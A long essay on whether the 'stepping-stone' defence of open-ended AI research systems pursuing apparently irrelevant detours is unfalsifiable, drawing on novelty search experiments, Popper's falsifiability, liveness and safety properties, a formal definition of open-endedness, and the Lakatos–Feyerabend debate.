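# The unfalsifiability objection to tolerating apparent irrelevance in open-ended AI research

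## What is the stepping-stone defence of research that looks irrelevant?

An open-ended system is one that keeps producing new artifacts or questions without a fixed final goal. The usual natural example is biological evolution, and artificial life researchers have tried for decades to produce something similar on a computer. In Tierra, a simulation from 1992, self-replicating programs compete for resources on a virtual machine, with no goal beyond surviving and copying themselves. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to scientific research itself. An AI research system that sets its own questions is given a broad area by a person, or no area at all. It lists candidate questions, screens them, picks one, runs the experiments and writes a paper, and may then start again from what it found.

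In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave a coding agent one or two sentences pointing it towards societal problems and open data. In five consecutive runs, the agent chose its own question and developed it into a revised paper without research advice from people. In an earlier development run on computer science, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication, and the agent seemed to Fujimura to be taking its topics from the resource limits of its own run.

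Nobody had specifically asked for work on caches, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was worth doing. This is not unusual. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) report that the agents in their Station environment put considerable effort into directions that human researchers find uninteresting or unpromising.

The stepping-stone defence is the claim that people should tolerate a detour in an AI system's research because it may prove to be a stepping stone. A detour is work that looks irrelevant, at the time, to what people want from the system. Some detours turn out to be stepping stones, meaning that without them people would have reached a valued result later or not at all. An agenda is the set of research directions that a system pursues over a period. It is off course when it no longer leads to results that people value, regardless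 of its distance from its starting goal. But the defence seems to leave nobody with grounds to call an agenda off course.

### Deception

In AI the defence comes mainly from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, computer scientists who developed it at the University of Central Florida. They first argued for it in papers on evolutionary algorithms, which breed and mutate candidate solutions over many generations, and then in a book for general readers, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015).

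The argument begins by treating discovery as a search through a space of possible things, nearly all of them worthless, for the few worth having. The searcher, who may be an inventor or an algorithm, usually steers by an objective function, which scores every candidate by how close it is to the goal. The searcher keeps the high scorers, varies them and scores the results. This works as long as each step on the route to the goal also raises the score.

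On many problems, following a measure of progress does not lead to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap. The way to free one's fingers is to push them further in, so anyone who measures progress by how free the fingers are will pull and stay stuck. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. On such a problem, the intermediate steps do not resemble the goal, so they score badly, and a searcher who keeps only high scorers discards them. The remaining candidates collect at a local optimum, which looks close to the goal but from which every small change looks worse.

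The more ambitious a goal is, the more intermediate steps it requires and the less anyone knows about what they look like. The gradient of its score therefore becomes less informative, according to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. Stanley and Lehman's favourite illustration in their book is the vacuum tube. Engineers first used vacuum tubes to detect radio signals, and the early computer ENIAC later needed more than 18,000 of them, as kingcnut recounts in *Review Essay*, a 2026 essay on the book. Someone in 1900 who wanted a computing machine and funded only work that looked like progress towards one would have had no reason to fund radio. Stanley and Lehman generalise this into a hypothesis they call provocative, quoted in FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a set of reading notes on the book: "Almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention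 in mind."

They say it makes good sense to set and pursue a goal that is only one stepping stone away, so they do not reject objectives altogether. In response to the apparent counterexample of the moon landings, kingcnut argues on their behalf that by the 1960s engineers could break much of the task into problems they knew how to attack, which nobody could do in 1865.

A commenter on a LessWrong review, *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, raises a more technical doubt about the book's stock example, a maze in which heading straight for the exit leads into a wall. The commenter points out that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, gets through such a maze efficiently if it has an appropriate heuristic, meaning a good estimate of the remaining distance. This is true of mazes, but it doesn't apply to the experiment behind the example, in which the algorithm was searching for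 a neural network that could drive a robot through the maze, not for a path. The commenter's point also depends on having an appropriate heuristic, which is missing when the goal is ambitious.

### Novelty search in the maze

Lehman and Stanley proposed to drop the goal from the score. Their algorithm, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from what the search has already produced. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in behaviour:

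ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here the μᵢ are the k behaviours most similar to x in the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours that were new when they appeared. A high ρ means that x sits in a sparsely visited region, so the algorithm breeds from x.

The test used a simulated robot with six distance sensors and a four-part compass pointing to the goal. A small neural network steered it. NEAT, an algorithm that starts from minimal networks and adds neurons and connections over time, evolved these networks under each of three scoring rules. The first rule scored a robot by how near to the goal it ended, the second by how novel its final position was, and the third at random. Each rule had 40 runs in each of two walled mazes, one medium and one hard, with dead ends that led close to the goal. A run ended with a solution or after 250,000 evaluations. Lehman and Stanley then removed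 two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could wander off into empty space, and ran the first two rules 100 times each.

| Scoring rule | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

In the medium maze both serious methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average against 56,334. In the hard maze the score for closeness did no better than chance. (A later passage of the paper gives it four successes instead of three.)

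This is strong evidence that closeness to a goal can be a useless guide even when the algorithm is capable of reaching that goal. Whether it supports tolerating detours in general depends on the last column. With the walls gone, a robot could always score as novel by stopping at a new spot outside, and learning to steer past obstacles brought no special reward. Performance did not drop significantly when Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run in the enclosed maze, which made the space of behaviours vastly larger, so the number of possible behaviours was not in itself the problem. The enclosure had helped because the only way to keep doing something new inside it was to learn to navigate. Stanley and Lehman's general answer, in the book, is that the world supplies its own constraints. Perhaps it does for robots and organisms, which are limited by physics. A system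 that produces research questions has much more room to produce something new without learning anything, and the maze results give no reason to expect its detours to be useful.

Novelty search also relied indirectly on some knowledge of the goal. The experimenters chose final position as the measure of behaviour because the task was to reach a place. When they used the closeness score instead, so that robots in quite different places counted as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

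### Picbreeder images as targets

The second experiment started from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors picked the images they liked from a set, and the software produced mutated offspring from them. They could publish a result, and others could branch off from it. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports that more than a thousand users produced almost 10,000 images over seven years. The site as a whole had no target, but its users still produced recognisable butterflies, cars and faces. One well-known image, the Skull, had ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

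In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) set each of six published images as a target. They kept the site's algorithm and image encoding, but replaced the human visitor with a score for similarity to the target and raised the population from 15 to 150. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations.

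| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

Even the successful copies of the Crescent came from clumsy networks, with about 20 functions and 26 connections compared with 7 of each in the original. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the score, which rises with each small patch that comes to look more like the target, so the network grows patch by patch and never acquires a basic regularity such as symmetry.

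They answer two possible objections to the result, that the algorithm was at fault and that the similarity score was. The same algorithm had already produced all six images. They had also checked the score on the Simple image, where it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs once the structure of the network was given. They argue that a better score would do worse on the harder targets, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and a more accurate measure of likeness would give them even lower scores.

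That reply is convincing as far as likeness goes, but the comparison is less even than it looks. The experiment removed both the human eye and the freedom from a target, so their effects can't be separated. Picbreeder's users also never had to produce a skull. They only had to find something they liked, which is far easier than matching one picture chosen afterwards from thousands. Woolley and Stanley partly concede this when they say that re-evolving the Skull from scratch would be virtually impossible for a person too. They respond that the proper result to consider is the site's steady output of interesting images, of which the Skull is only one. That is fair, but the experiment then shows only that aiming at a distant picture by resemblance fails. The defence of detours also needs some idea of how many Picbreeder branches led to anything, which the experiment does not measure.

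### Interestingness, and when to stop

Stanley and Lehman recommend searching by interestingness instead of by objective, which is different from wandering at random. An interesting idea, in their book, is one that opens up new possibilities, and novelty is only a rough shortcut to interestingness. In their view, a searcher should compare the present position with the past instead of with a desired future. They describe the good searcher as a treasure hunter who collects stepping stones without knowing where they lead. According to Matuschak's notes summarizing the book, this means giving up any sense of control over the destination.

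Calling an idea interesting can mean that it will open new possibilities, or that a person with experience of the field finds it interesting now. Only the second sense can help to choose between detours, because nobody can observe the first beforehand. kingcnut takes this second sense, which is close to taste, from the book, along with the claim that experts in most fields know junk when they see it. Woolley and Stanley later built it into a maze experiment in which a human user picks the behaviours that look interesting and novelty search assists. On this reading, the defence doesn't protect a direction that every competent judge finds dull. But it then depends on the judge, and an AI research system that sets its own questions usually also judges for itself what is interesting.

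EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, is an early example of how much a judge can matter. It wrote and revised its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier critique that the program's practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and cut off unproductive directions by hand.

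Taste may tell a searcher where to go next, but it is much less clear that it tells anyone when to give up. Stanley and Lehman urge people to abandon objectives, and they write that great achievers drop their original aim when a better opportunity appears. They give no matching rule for abandoning a line of exploration that has gone nowhere for a long time. The maze experiments didn't need one, because their stopping criteria came from outside the novelty score. The experimenters fixed a budget of evaluations and checked every robot against the goal, since, as they note, novelty search needs that check to determine when to stop. Without a goal or a budget, the search has no natural end, and an agenda without a final goal already lacks one of the two.

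### The defence and the objection to it

Put into premises, and carried over from mazes and pictures to AI research, the defence runs as follows.

1. Many of the results that people value most depended on earlier stepping stones.
2. Those stepping stones often did not resemble the later result, so that at the time they looked irrelevant to anyone who wanted it.
3. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which irrelevant-looking pieces of work will prove to be stepping stones.
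4. Whoever stops a detour because it looks irrelevant may therefore be throwing away a stepping stone.
5. So people should tolerate a detour, because it may prove to be a stepping stone.

The two experiments support the second premise, and the history of the vacuum tube illustrates the first two. The third premise is stronger than either experiment can establish, since a poor score for resemblance does not rule out other signs of promise. Stanley and Lehman's own trust in interestingness suggests that such signs exist. The last step is the weakest, because "may prove" is true of nearly any piece of work, and the conclusion leaves out both the resources the detour takes and how long people should wait.

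The objection starts from the claim that the mere possibility of a later benefit is enough to excuse a detour. That would excuse every detour, because a later benefit is always possible. Suppose that an AI research system spends a year studying the caching behaviour of its own machine and produces nothing that anyone wants. A defender can say that the useful result is still to come, and can say the same after ten years or about the next obscure topic the system takes up. The defence therefore looks unfalsifiable, because no finite set of observations would contradict it. It also applies equally well to fruitful and worthless agendas, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to keep running.

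Atomic Object's *A Review of "Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned"*, a company blog post, makes a milder complaint about the book. The reviewer finds the core ideas thought-provoking but objects that Stanley relies on "hand-wavy arguments" and does not try to validate his assertions. Better and more plentiful evidence would answer that complaint, but not the unfalsifiability objection, unless the defender first said what evidence would count against the defence.

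## In what sense is the defence unfalsifiable?

Only a statement can be falsifiable or unfalsifiable, so the charge depends on which statement a defender is making. People who use the stepping-stone defence tend to run three together:

- **The historical claim:** some detours have been stepping stones.
- **The promise:** this particular detour will prove to be one.
- **The policy:** apparent irrelevance should never count against an agenda.

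People can check the historical claim against the record. One good case is enough to establish that some detours were stepping stones, and the vacuum tube is a reasonable candidate. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that no past detour was a stepping stone, which is a finite task but a hopelessly large one. Hardly anyone doubts the claim, but it supports very little, because "some" could mean one detour in ten or one in ten million. We can't infer anything about an AI system's study of caching from the fact that work on radio once helped people build computers.

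The policy is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, and no observation can contradict it. The same is true of "look both ways before crossing", so calling the policy unfalsifiable is correct but not much of a criticism. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of empirical science, likewise treats his own rules of method as conventions, like the rules of chess. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959), he writes that his only reason for proposing falsifiability as a criterion is that it is fruitful.

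People can also investigate whether a policy is fruitful. "Research groups that tolerate every detour produce more valued results on the same budget than groups that tolerate none" is an ordinary empirical claim. The maze experiment tested something like it on a small scale by comparing two scoring rules.

Popper also had a supreme rule, that the other rules of scientific method must not protect any statement in science against falsification. The statement at risk here is "this agenda is leading to results that people value". Someone who follows the policy doesn't count the work's apparent irrelevance as evidence against that statement, but still counts other evidence, such as ten years without a useful result. The statement becomes completely protected only when the defender answers those ten years with the promise that a useful result is on its way. Popper gave an example of such a promise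 from physics. The philosopher Hugo Dingler believed that someone would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation. Popper replied that scientists can disregard a bare appeal to derivations that nobody has found yet.

### A promise without a date

The charge of unfalsifiability therefore applies mainly to the promise. For a detour d, it has this form:

there is a time t, later than now, at which d has paid off.

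At any date, an observer can report only that d has not paid off so far. Popper calls a theory falsifiable if at least one possible observation statement, which he calls a potential falsifier, is inconsistent with it. "Nothing had come of d by 2030" is consistent with the promise, and would be with any later year, so it is not a potential falsifier. "Nothing will ever come of d" contradicts the promise, but nobody can observe that.

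Elsewhere in the same book, Popper calls statements such as "there are white ravens" strictly existential. A single white raven would verify this one, but no number of black ravens could falsify it, because it is not limited to any region of space or time and nobody can search the whole world. A law of nature, by contrast, prohibits something, so one counterexample refutes it, while no finite number of agreeing observations can prove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses unicorns to make the same point about existential statements, since failing to see one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

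The promise is not strictly existential in Popper's sense, because it is about a particular detour. But Popper argued that strictly existential statements cannot be falsified because no one can search the whole world, and similarly no one can observe the whole future. A payoff would verify the promise, but no wait, however long, would contradict it. A long wait may still make the promise less believable without refuting it.

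Popper added that an existential statement, though unfalsifiable in isolation, can add testable content to a theory that it belongs to. Chemists could infer from the periodic system that element 72 existed, but they looked for it in vain until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties. A defender of the caching study could similarly explain how it will pay off, for instance by halving the cost of long experiments. Others could then check whether it does. But the defence gets its appeal from cases like the vacuum tube, where nobody at the time could have given such an explanation. A defender who has an explanation can argue from it directly and hardly needs the stepping-stone defence.

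The detour itself can still be scientific. A paper on caching may contain falsifiable hypotheses about which data a machine should keep in memory, and they may even be true. But nobody can falsify the claim that the paper will one day matter.

People may also reject the promise without refuting it. A forum thread, *karl popper summoning demons*, quotes a passage in which Popper discusses the claim that there is a spell that summons the devil. He could easily have widened his criterion to count such claims as empirical, since in principle someone might verify them. He preferred not to, because denying that the claim is empirical leaves people free to reject it on grounds other than observation. A funder may likewise turn down the promise because the defender has given no reason to believe it, or because the work costs too much. The defender can't answer that nobody has shown the detour to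 be worthless, because nobody could show that.

### Liveness and safety

Computer scientists developed a precise version of this distinction for programs that run several processes at once. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeating forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set.

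Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, such as two processes entering a critical section of code at the same time. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, such as the program finishing. To state this exactly, let α be any finite sequence of states and β any infinite one, and let αβ be the run that begins with α and continues with β. A property P is a liveness property if and only if

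∀α ∃β : αβ ∈ P

In words, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P. Alpern and Schneider put it that no partial execution is irremediable, and they add a line from Cicero in a footnote: "While there's life there's hope." For safety, let σ be a complete run and σᵢ its first i states. P is a safety property if and only if, for every σ,

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β : σᵢβ ∉ P

If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A finite run can show that a program lacks a safety property but can never show that it lacks a liveness property.

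The promise resembles a liveness property. So does the broader claim that every detour eventually proves useful. That claim matches what Alpern and Schneider call a leads-to property, meaning that whenever an event of one type occurs, an event of another type eventually follows. Their example is a system that eventually serves every request.

A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the claim is that the detour will pay off within five years, then five years of observation can refute it, because nothing that happens later can make it true. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend challenged his fellow philosopher Imre Lakatos on whether any such deadline can be more than arbitrary.

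Some promises combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and they give the example of an "until" property, where one type of event eventually happens and only events of another type come before it. A research equivalent might be "This work will pay off eventually, and until it does, every year will bring a publishable result." A year with neither a payoff nor a publishable result refutes the whole promise but not its first half, which a defender can go on repeating.

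The comparison with programs is only an analogy. Research has no agreed list of states, and people disagree about what counts as a payoff. No agenda runs forever. The definition of liveness also requires a good continuation from every point, while some detours do come to a definite end, as when a mathematician proves that the object a system was searching for cannot exist. (Even then, the search may have produced a useful by-product.)

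I think a further difference hurts the defence most. Programmers routinely rely on liveness properties without having to watch a program forever. They study its code and give what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which typically means finding a quantity that falls as the program runs and cannot fall forever. A defender of a detour could likewise support the promise of a useful result with a measure of the remaining distance to it that shrinks as the work proceeds. But Stanley and Lehman's case for detours starts from the idea that ambitious searches have no reliable measure of that kind, so it removes the most obvious way of showing that a given detour will lead to a useful result.

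### What a bare possibility supports

A defender can drop the promise and claim only that the detour may prove to be a stepping stone, which is how the defence itself words it. This weaker claim is true, or nearly true, of the caching study, so nobody needs to falsify it.

The defence that a project may lead to something valuable applies to every other project too. Suppose an AI research system can spend the next month on caching, on number patterns in licence plates, or on the malaria vaccine that its sponsors asked for. If the possibility of a valuable result is a reason to work on caching, it is an equally good reason to work on licence plates or the vaccine, so it can't favour any of the three.

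The same fault affects the warning that stopping a detour may throw away a stepping stone. Continuing it may also throw one away, because the computing time could have gone to a different detour. The warning seems to favour continuing only because the defender has mentioned just one of the possible detours.

Popper noticed a similar fault in some uses of probability. Given enough time, randomly moving particles will almost certainly go through a period in which they happen to move just as the law of gravity requires. Someone could "explain" gravity, or any other regularity, as a coincidence of this kind. Popper objected that such reasoning would allow people to expect anything they liked. A defender of detours could similarly argue that any piece of work will almost certainly contribute to something eventually. This premise is far stronger than the claim that it might, but it still gives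 no reason to prefer caching to licence plates.

This fault is separate from unfalsifiability, so fixing one does not fix the other. Adding a deadline to the claim that a piece of work "may" prove useful makes no difference, since almost any work may prove useful within five years. A claim can also favour one detour and still be impossible to refute, as when someone predicts that the caching study will prove useful one day but makes no such prediction for the licence plates.

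The defender needs a comparison to choose between options. Stanley and Lehman compare following novelty with following resemblance to the goal, and following novelty worked better in the enclosed mazes. This is a reason to prefer some exploration to direct work when a problem is likely to be deceptive. It doesn't help the defender choose between caching and licence plates, a choice Stanley and Lehman would make by interestingness. The argument from bare possibility is therefore weaker than the book's argument, although it is the easiest form of the defence to repeat.

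### Would direct work have got there sooner?

When a detour does lead to a useful result, a critic can always reply that direct work would have reached it sooner. Defenders may respond that nobody can refute this claim either, so if their promise of an eventual benefit is suspect for that reason, the critic's reply is too.

I think the counter-charge is fair for single historical episodes. Nobody can rerun the first half of the twentieth century without radio to see when the computer would have arrived. But the defender faces the same obstacle, because calling the vacuum tube a stepping stone is also a claim about what would have happened without it. Even verifying a promise is less straightforward than sighting a white raven, because it isn't enough to find a valued result with the detour somewhere in its past.

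The critic's claim has the advantage of setting a deadline, since "sooner" means before the result actually arrived. If researchers can repeat a search, they can therefore give the direct method the same budget and see whether it succeeds. In the hard maze, the direct method mostly failed where novelty search succeeded. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes another case, an algorithm called POET. It trains a population of simulated agents, each paired with an environment that changes during training, and occasionally moves agents between environments. Some of the agents eventually solve environments that direct optimization cannot. For these tasks and these direct methods, the critic's claim was refutable and turned out to be false.

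The critic may respond that a better direct method would have succeeded. If the critic names the method, someone can try it. If not, the critic is claiming only that some direct method would have got there sooner, and no finite number of failed methods can refute that. The critic has then made the defender's mistake, because the critic can always appeal to another untried method, just as the defender can always appeal to more time.

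The comparison is easier to make with AI research systems than with human research. An experimenter can start many copies of a system from the same point, forbid the detour in half of them, and compare what the two halves produce. The experiment might be expensive and would measure only the detour's average effect, but it would provide evidence about a counterfactual that historians have to guess at.

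A critic who objects only that the defence gives no reason to continue doesn't need a view on how direct work would have gone, but one who wants to move the budget to direct work does, and should give some evidence for that view.

### A formal definition of open-endedness

If the promise cannot be tested, a defender might hope to rest the case on the system's open-endedness, which perhaps can be. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define open-endedness formally. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂ and so on. After seeing the artifacts up to time t, the observer uses a statistical model to predict a later artifact X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction is, and E is its expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if the sequence meets two conditions.

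Novelty: ∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: ∀T, ∀t < T, ∀T > t′ > t : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty requires that, for an observer who stops learning at time t, every later artifact is eventually followed by a more surprising one. Learnability requires that a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues illustrate both with a research student who reads another lab's papers. The student finds the work novel if there is always a more surprising paper to come, and learnable if the earlier papers help predict the next one.

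Together the conditions exclude some kinds of worthless output. A television showing random static is learnable, but it stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. A system that kept generating random research questions would fail in one of these two ways.

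Finite evidence bears very differently on the two conditions. Novelty requires that "there is a later T′" but, like the promise, sets no limit on how much later. Even after a thousand dull artifacts, a surprising one may still come. The exception is a loss with a maximum value, since an artifact that reaches the maximum leaves no room for a more surprising one. Unlike the promise, novelty can't be verified by a finite record either, because the condition has to hold again after every new artifact. Hughes and colleagues quote an earlier definition by Sigaud and colleagues that also has no time limit, in which there must always be a later time when the observer meets something new.

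Learnability makes no "there is" claim, so a single case in which a longer history fails to improve the expected prediction is enough to refute it, as with a safety property. In practice the refutation is statistical, because the condition concerns expected losses and one run supplies only one sample of each. Hughes and colleagues note that an observer could estimate the expectation by averaging over identical copies of the system. They also suggest a more practical version, in which a longer history may sometimes fail to improve the prediction, provided the probability of this stays below some small δ.

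They also introduce a time horizon τ, because real observers do not watch forever. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, so they call it finitely open-ended with a horizon of about one month. They predict that with ten times the computing power, AdA would almost certainly not be open-ended. A month of dull output could not establish that by itself, so they rely on knowing that AdA's neural network and its space of tasks are both limited. This is like a programmer reading the code, and it suggests how a critic might challenge the promise too. If a system can pose only a limited range of questions and has already used them up, there is little point in waiting for another.

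Neither condition guarantees relevance to people. The definition has no term for usefulness, and what counts as interesting depends on which features the observer's loss function measures. Hughes and colleagues want human observers to take priority, but a person can learn from a series of artifacts, and find each more surprising than the last, without wanting any of them. A lab that published increasingly strange papers on one machine's caching behaviour could satisfy both conditions for the student who reads them, even if its agenda was off course by any ordinary standard. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended system in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins may "rabbit-hole" into obscure theorems or useless proteins. They regard directing such a system towards any objective while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem.

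## How did Lakatos and Feyerabend argue over the same problem?

Around 1970, the philosophers of science Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend argued over how long scientists may carry on with work that seems to be failing, in the hope that it will succeed later. This question is much like the one about detours. Lakatos wanted a standard that would let scientists be patient but would still condemn some research. Feyerabend, his friend, thought that no fixed standard could do both. Each wrote an essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), and they planned a larger exchange in which Feyerabend would attack and Lakatos would reply. Feyerabend published his attack as *Against Method* in 1975, the year after Lakatos died.

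### Why Lakatos let scientists keep refuted theories

On a simple reading of Popper, scientists should reject a theory as soon as a well-tested observation contradicts it. Lakatos called this naive falsificationism, and he objected that an observation never contradicts a theory on its own. Let H be the theory, A the other assumptions that scientists need to get a prediction out of it, and O the prediction:

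If H and A, then O.
O is false.
So H and A are not both true.

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) imagines astronomers who test a theory of gravitation on satellites circling a distant radio star. Their radio telescope gives positions that the theory rules out. They could give up either the theory of gravitation or the theory of radio optics they used to interpret the signals, because the conflict doesn't show which is false. Lakatos concludes that a refutation shows that something needs revising, but is not a sufficient reason to reject the theory under test.

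Scientists have kept refuted theories for a long time. Astronomers accepted Mercury's orbit as an anomaly for Newton's theory 85 years before they accepted it as a refutation, and by then they had Einstein's theory to replace Newton's.

In his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, Lakatos tells a longer story about the physician William Prout, who claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and worked to improve purification. By 1860 the chemist Stas had lost patience and declared the idea without foundation, while his colleague Marignac replied that imperfect methods might still explain the differences. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school worked out that two elements can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ physically, so chemical methods could never have separated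 them, and a century after Prout made his claim it had become central to atomic theory.

Chemists who followed a rule of dropping refuted theories would have dropped Prout's. But Lakatos admits that he tidied up the history, since Prout actually denied that there were any anomalies and gave chlorine a weight of exactly 36. Lakatos also says that the decisive step was a by-product of a distant research programme. The story is therefore better evidence that a failing idea can be right than that its supporters will show that it is right by persisting.

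### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos wanted to judge a series of theories instead of a single one. He called a series a research programme if its theories share a hard core, meaning central claims that its supporters decide not to give up. When a prediction fails, they change the auxiliary assumptions, which he called the protective belt. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians kept these laws and looked for an unseen body pulling on the planet.

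People could save any theory in this way, so Lakatos restricts the changes that count as progress. Let Nₙ be the set of novel predictions that Tₙ makes, meaning predictions of facts that were improbable or even impossible in the light of earlier knowledge. A programme is theoretically progressive if every new theory in it makes at least one:

∀n > 1 : Nₙ ≠ ∅

It is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of these predictions. Lakatos doesn't require a success at every step, only "every now and then". Without a time limit, that amounts to

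∀n ∃m > n : observation confirms some member of Nₘ

A programme that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other programme is degenerating. Lakatos's favourite example of success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to correctly predict a comet's return decades in advance. His favourite example of failure was Marxism, because Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and only explained after the event why it had happened in Russia.

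The first condition works like a safety property, because one new theory without a novel prediction breaks it. The second works like a liveness property, and Lakatos says checking it may take an indefinite time.

Even the first condition can be hard to apply at the time. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, seemed for decades to be only a new interpretation of old facts. Then in 1905 it explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, and scientists came to see it as a source of new facts about atoms. Lakatos therefore wanted to shelter young programmes from powerful rivals "for a while". He also held that nobody can rationally rule out that a degenerating programme will recover.

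### Carnap and the degenerating problem shift

Philosophers and mathematicians do not set out to predict observations, so novel predictions are no help in judging their work. Lakatos had already proposed another criterion for such work in his 1968 paper "Changes in the Problem of Inductive Logic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) quotes the paper and explains that it was aimed at the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

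Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. To do this he had to solve a series of smaller problems, which led to even smaller ones. He and his followers solved some of them, so the programme looked busy and successful to the people working on it, but it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Popper's attempts to refute Carnap all failed, and it was commonly thought that Carnap had won their debate. Lakatos accepted that the refutations had failed, but argued that Carnap's programme had still strayed from its original problem.

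Under the criterion, a programme may leave its original problem unsolved and solve another, as long as the new problem is more interesting and important. If the new problem is less interesting, Lakatos calls the change a degenerating problem shift. In the extreme case, the only problems left are ones that researchers created while trying to solve the original.

This criterion suits open-ended research well because it does not penalise a change of goal or require anyone to find a mistake in a particular paper. It closely fits the caching example, where Fujimura's coding agent seemed to be studying difficulties it had met only because it was doing research. An agenda consisting only of such topics would be close to Lakatos's extreme case.

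The criterion is harder to apply while the work is under way. Somebody has to judge which problem is more interesting, and Carnap's followers would hardly have accepted Lakatos's judgement. Successful programmes also create many of their own problems. In Lakatos's account, Newton began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed, point-like sun. His third law of motion ruled this out, so he let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets and replaced the points with solid balls, which led to mathematical difficulties that delayed his *Principia* by more than a decade. No observation prompted either the moving sun or the solid balls.

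During that decade, an outsider could reasonably have complained that Newton was working only on problems he had created himself. Newton's later models explained many facts about the real planets, but the outsider could not have known in advance that they would. Carnap's urn models never did the same for scientific theories, at least in Lakatos's view.

### Feyerabend's dilemma

Feyerabend agreed with much of this. In "Consolations for the Specialist", his essay in the volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, he recommends multiplying rival theories and sticking to them despite difficulties. In his view, nobody has to stifle an idea, however bizarre it seems, a position that comes close to the stepping-stone defence.

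Feyerabend objects to Lakatos's claim to have a standard for judging research programmes. Lakatos judges a programme only after it has had time to develop. Feyerabend replies that the standard has practical force only with a time limit, because what looks like degeneration may be the beginning of a much longer advance. But one can ask of any limit, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had complained that naive falsificationists give up on theories too soon, and someone could make the same complaint about any limit he set. Without a limit, nobody knows when to apply the standard, and Feyerabend calls it a "verbal ornament".

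The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the same dilemma in terms of advice. If the standard requires scientists to leave degenerating programmes and funders to stop funding them, it will end some programmes that would have recovered. If it doesn't require anyone to stop, it is hard to distinguish from Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes". Feyerabend compared such a standard to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone.

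In his 1970 essay, Lakatos anticipates the suspicion that so much tolerance means anything goes, and calls it unfounded. He points out that experiments routinely decide between successive versions of a theory within one programme. Between rival programmes, he says, the losing one is finally defeated if it makes no comeback after "sustained effort". But he doesn't say how much effort is enough, which is what Feyerabend was asking. One might estimate this by weighing what is lost by waiting against how often late successes occur, but Lakatos did not attempt it.

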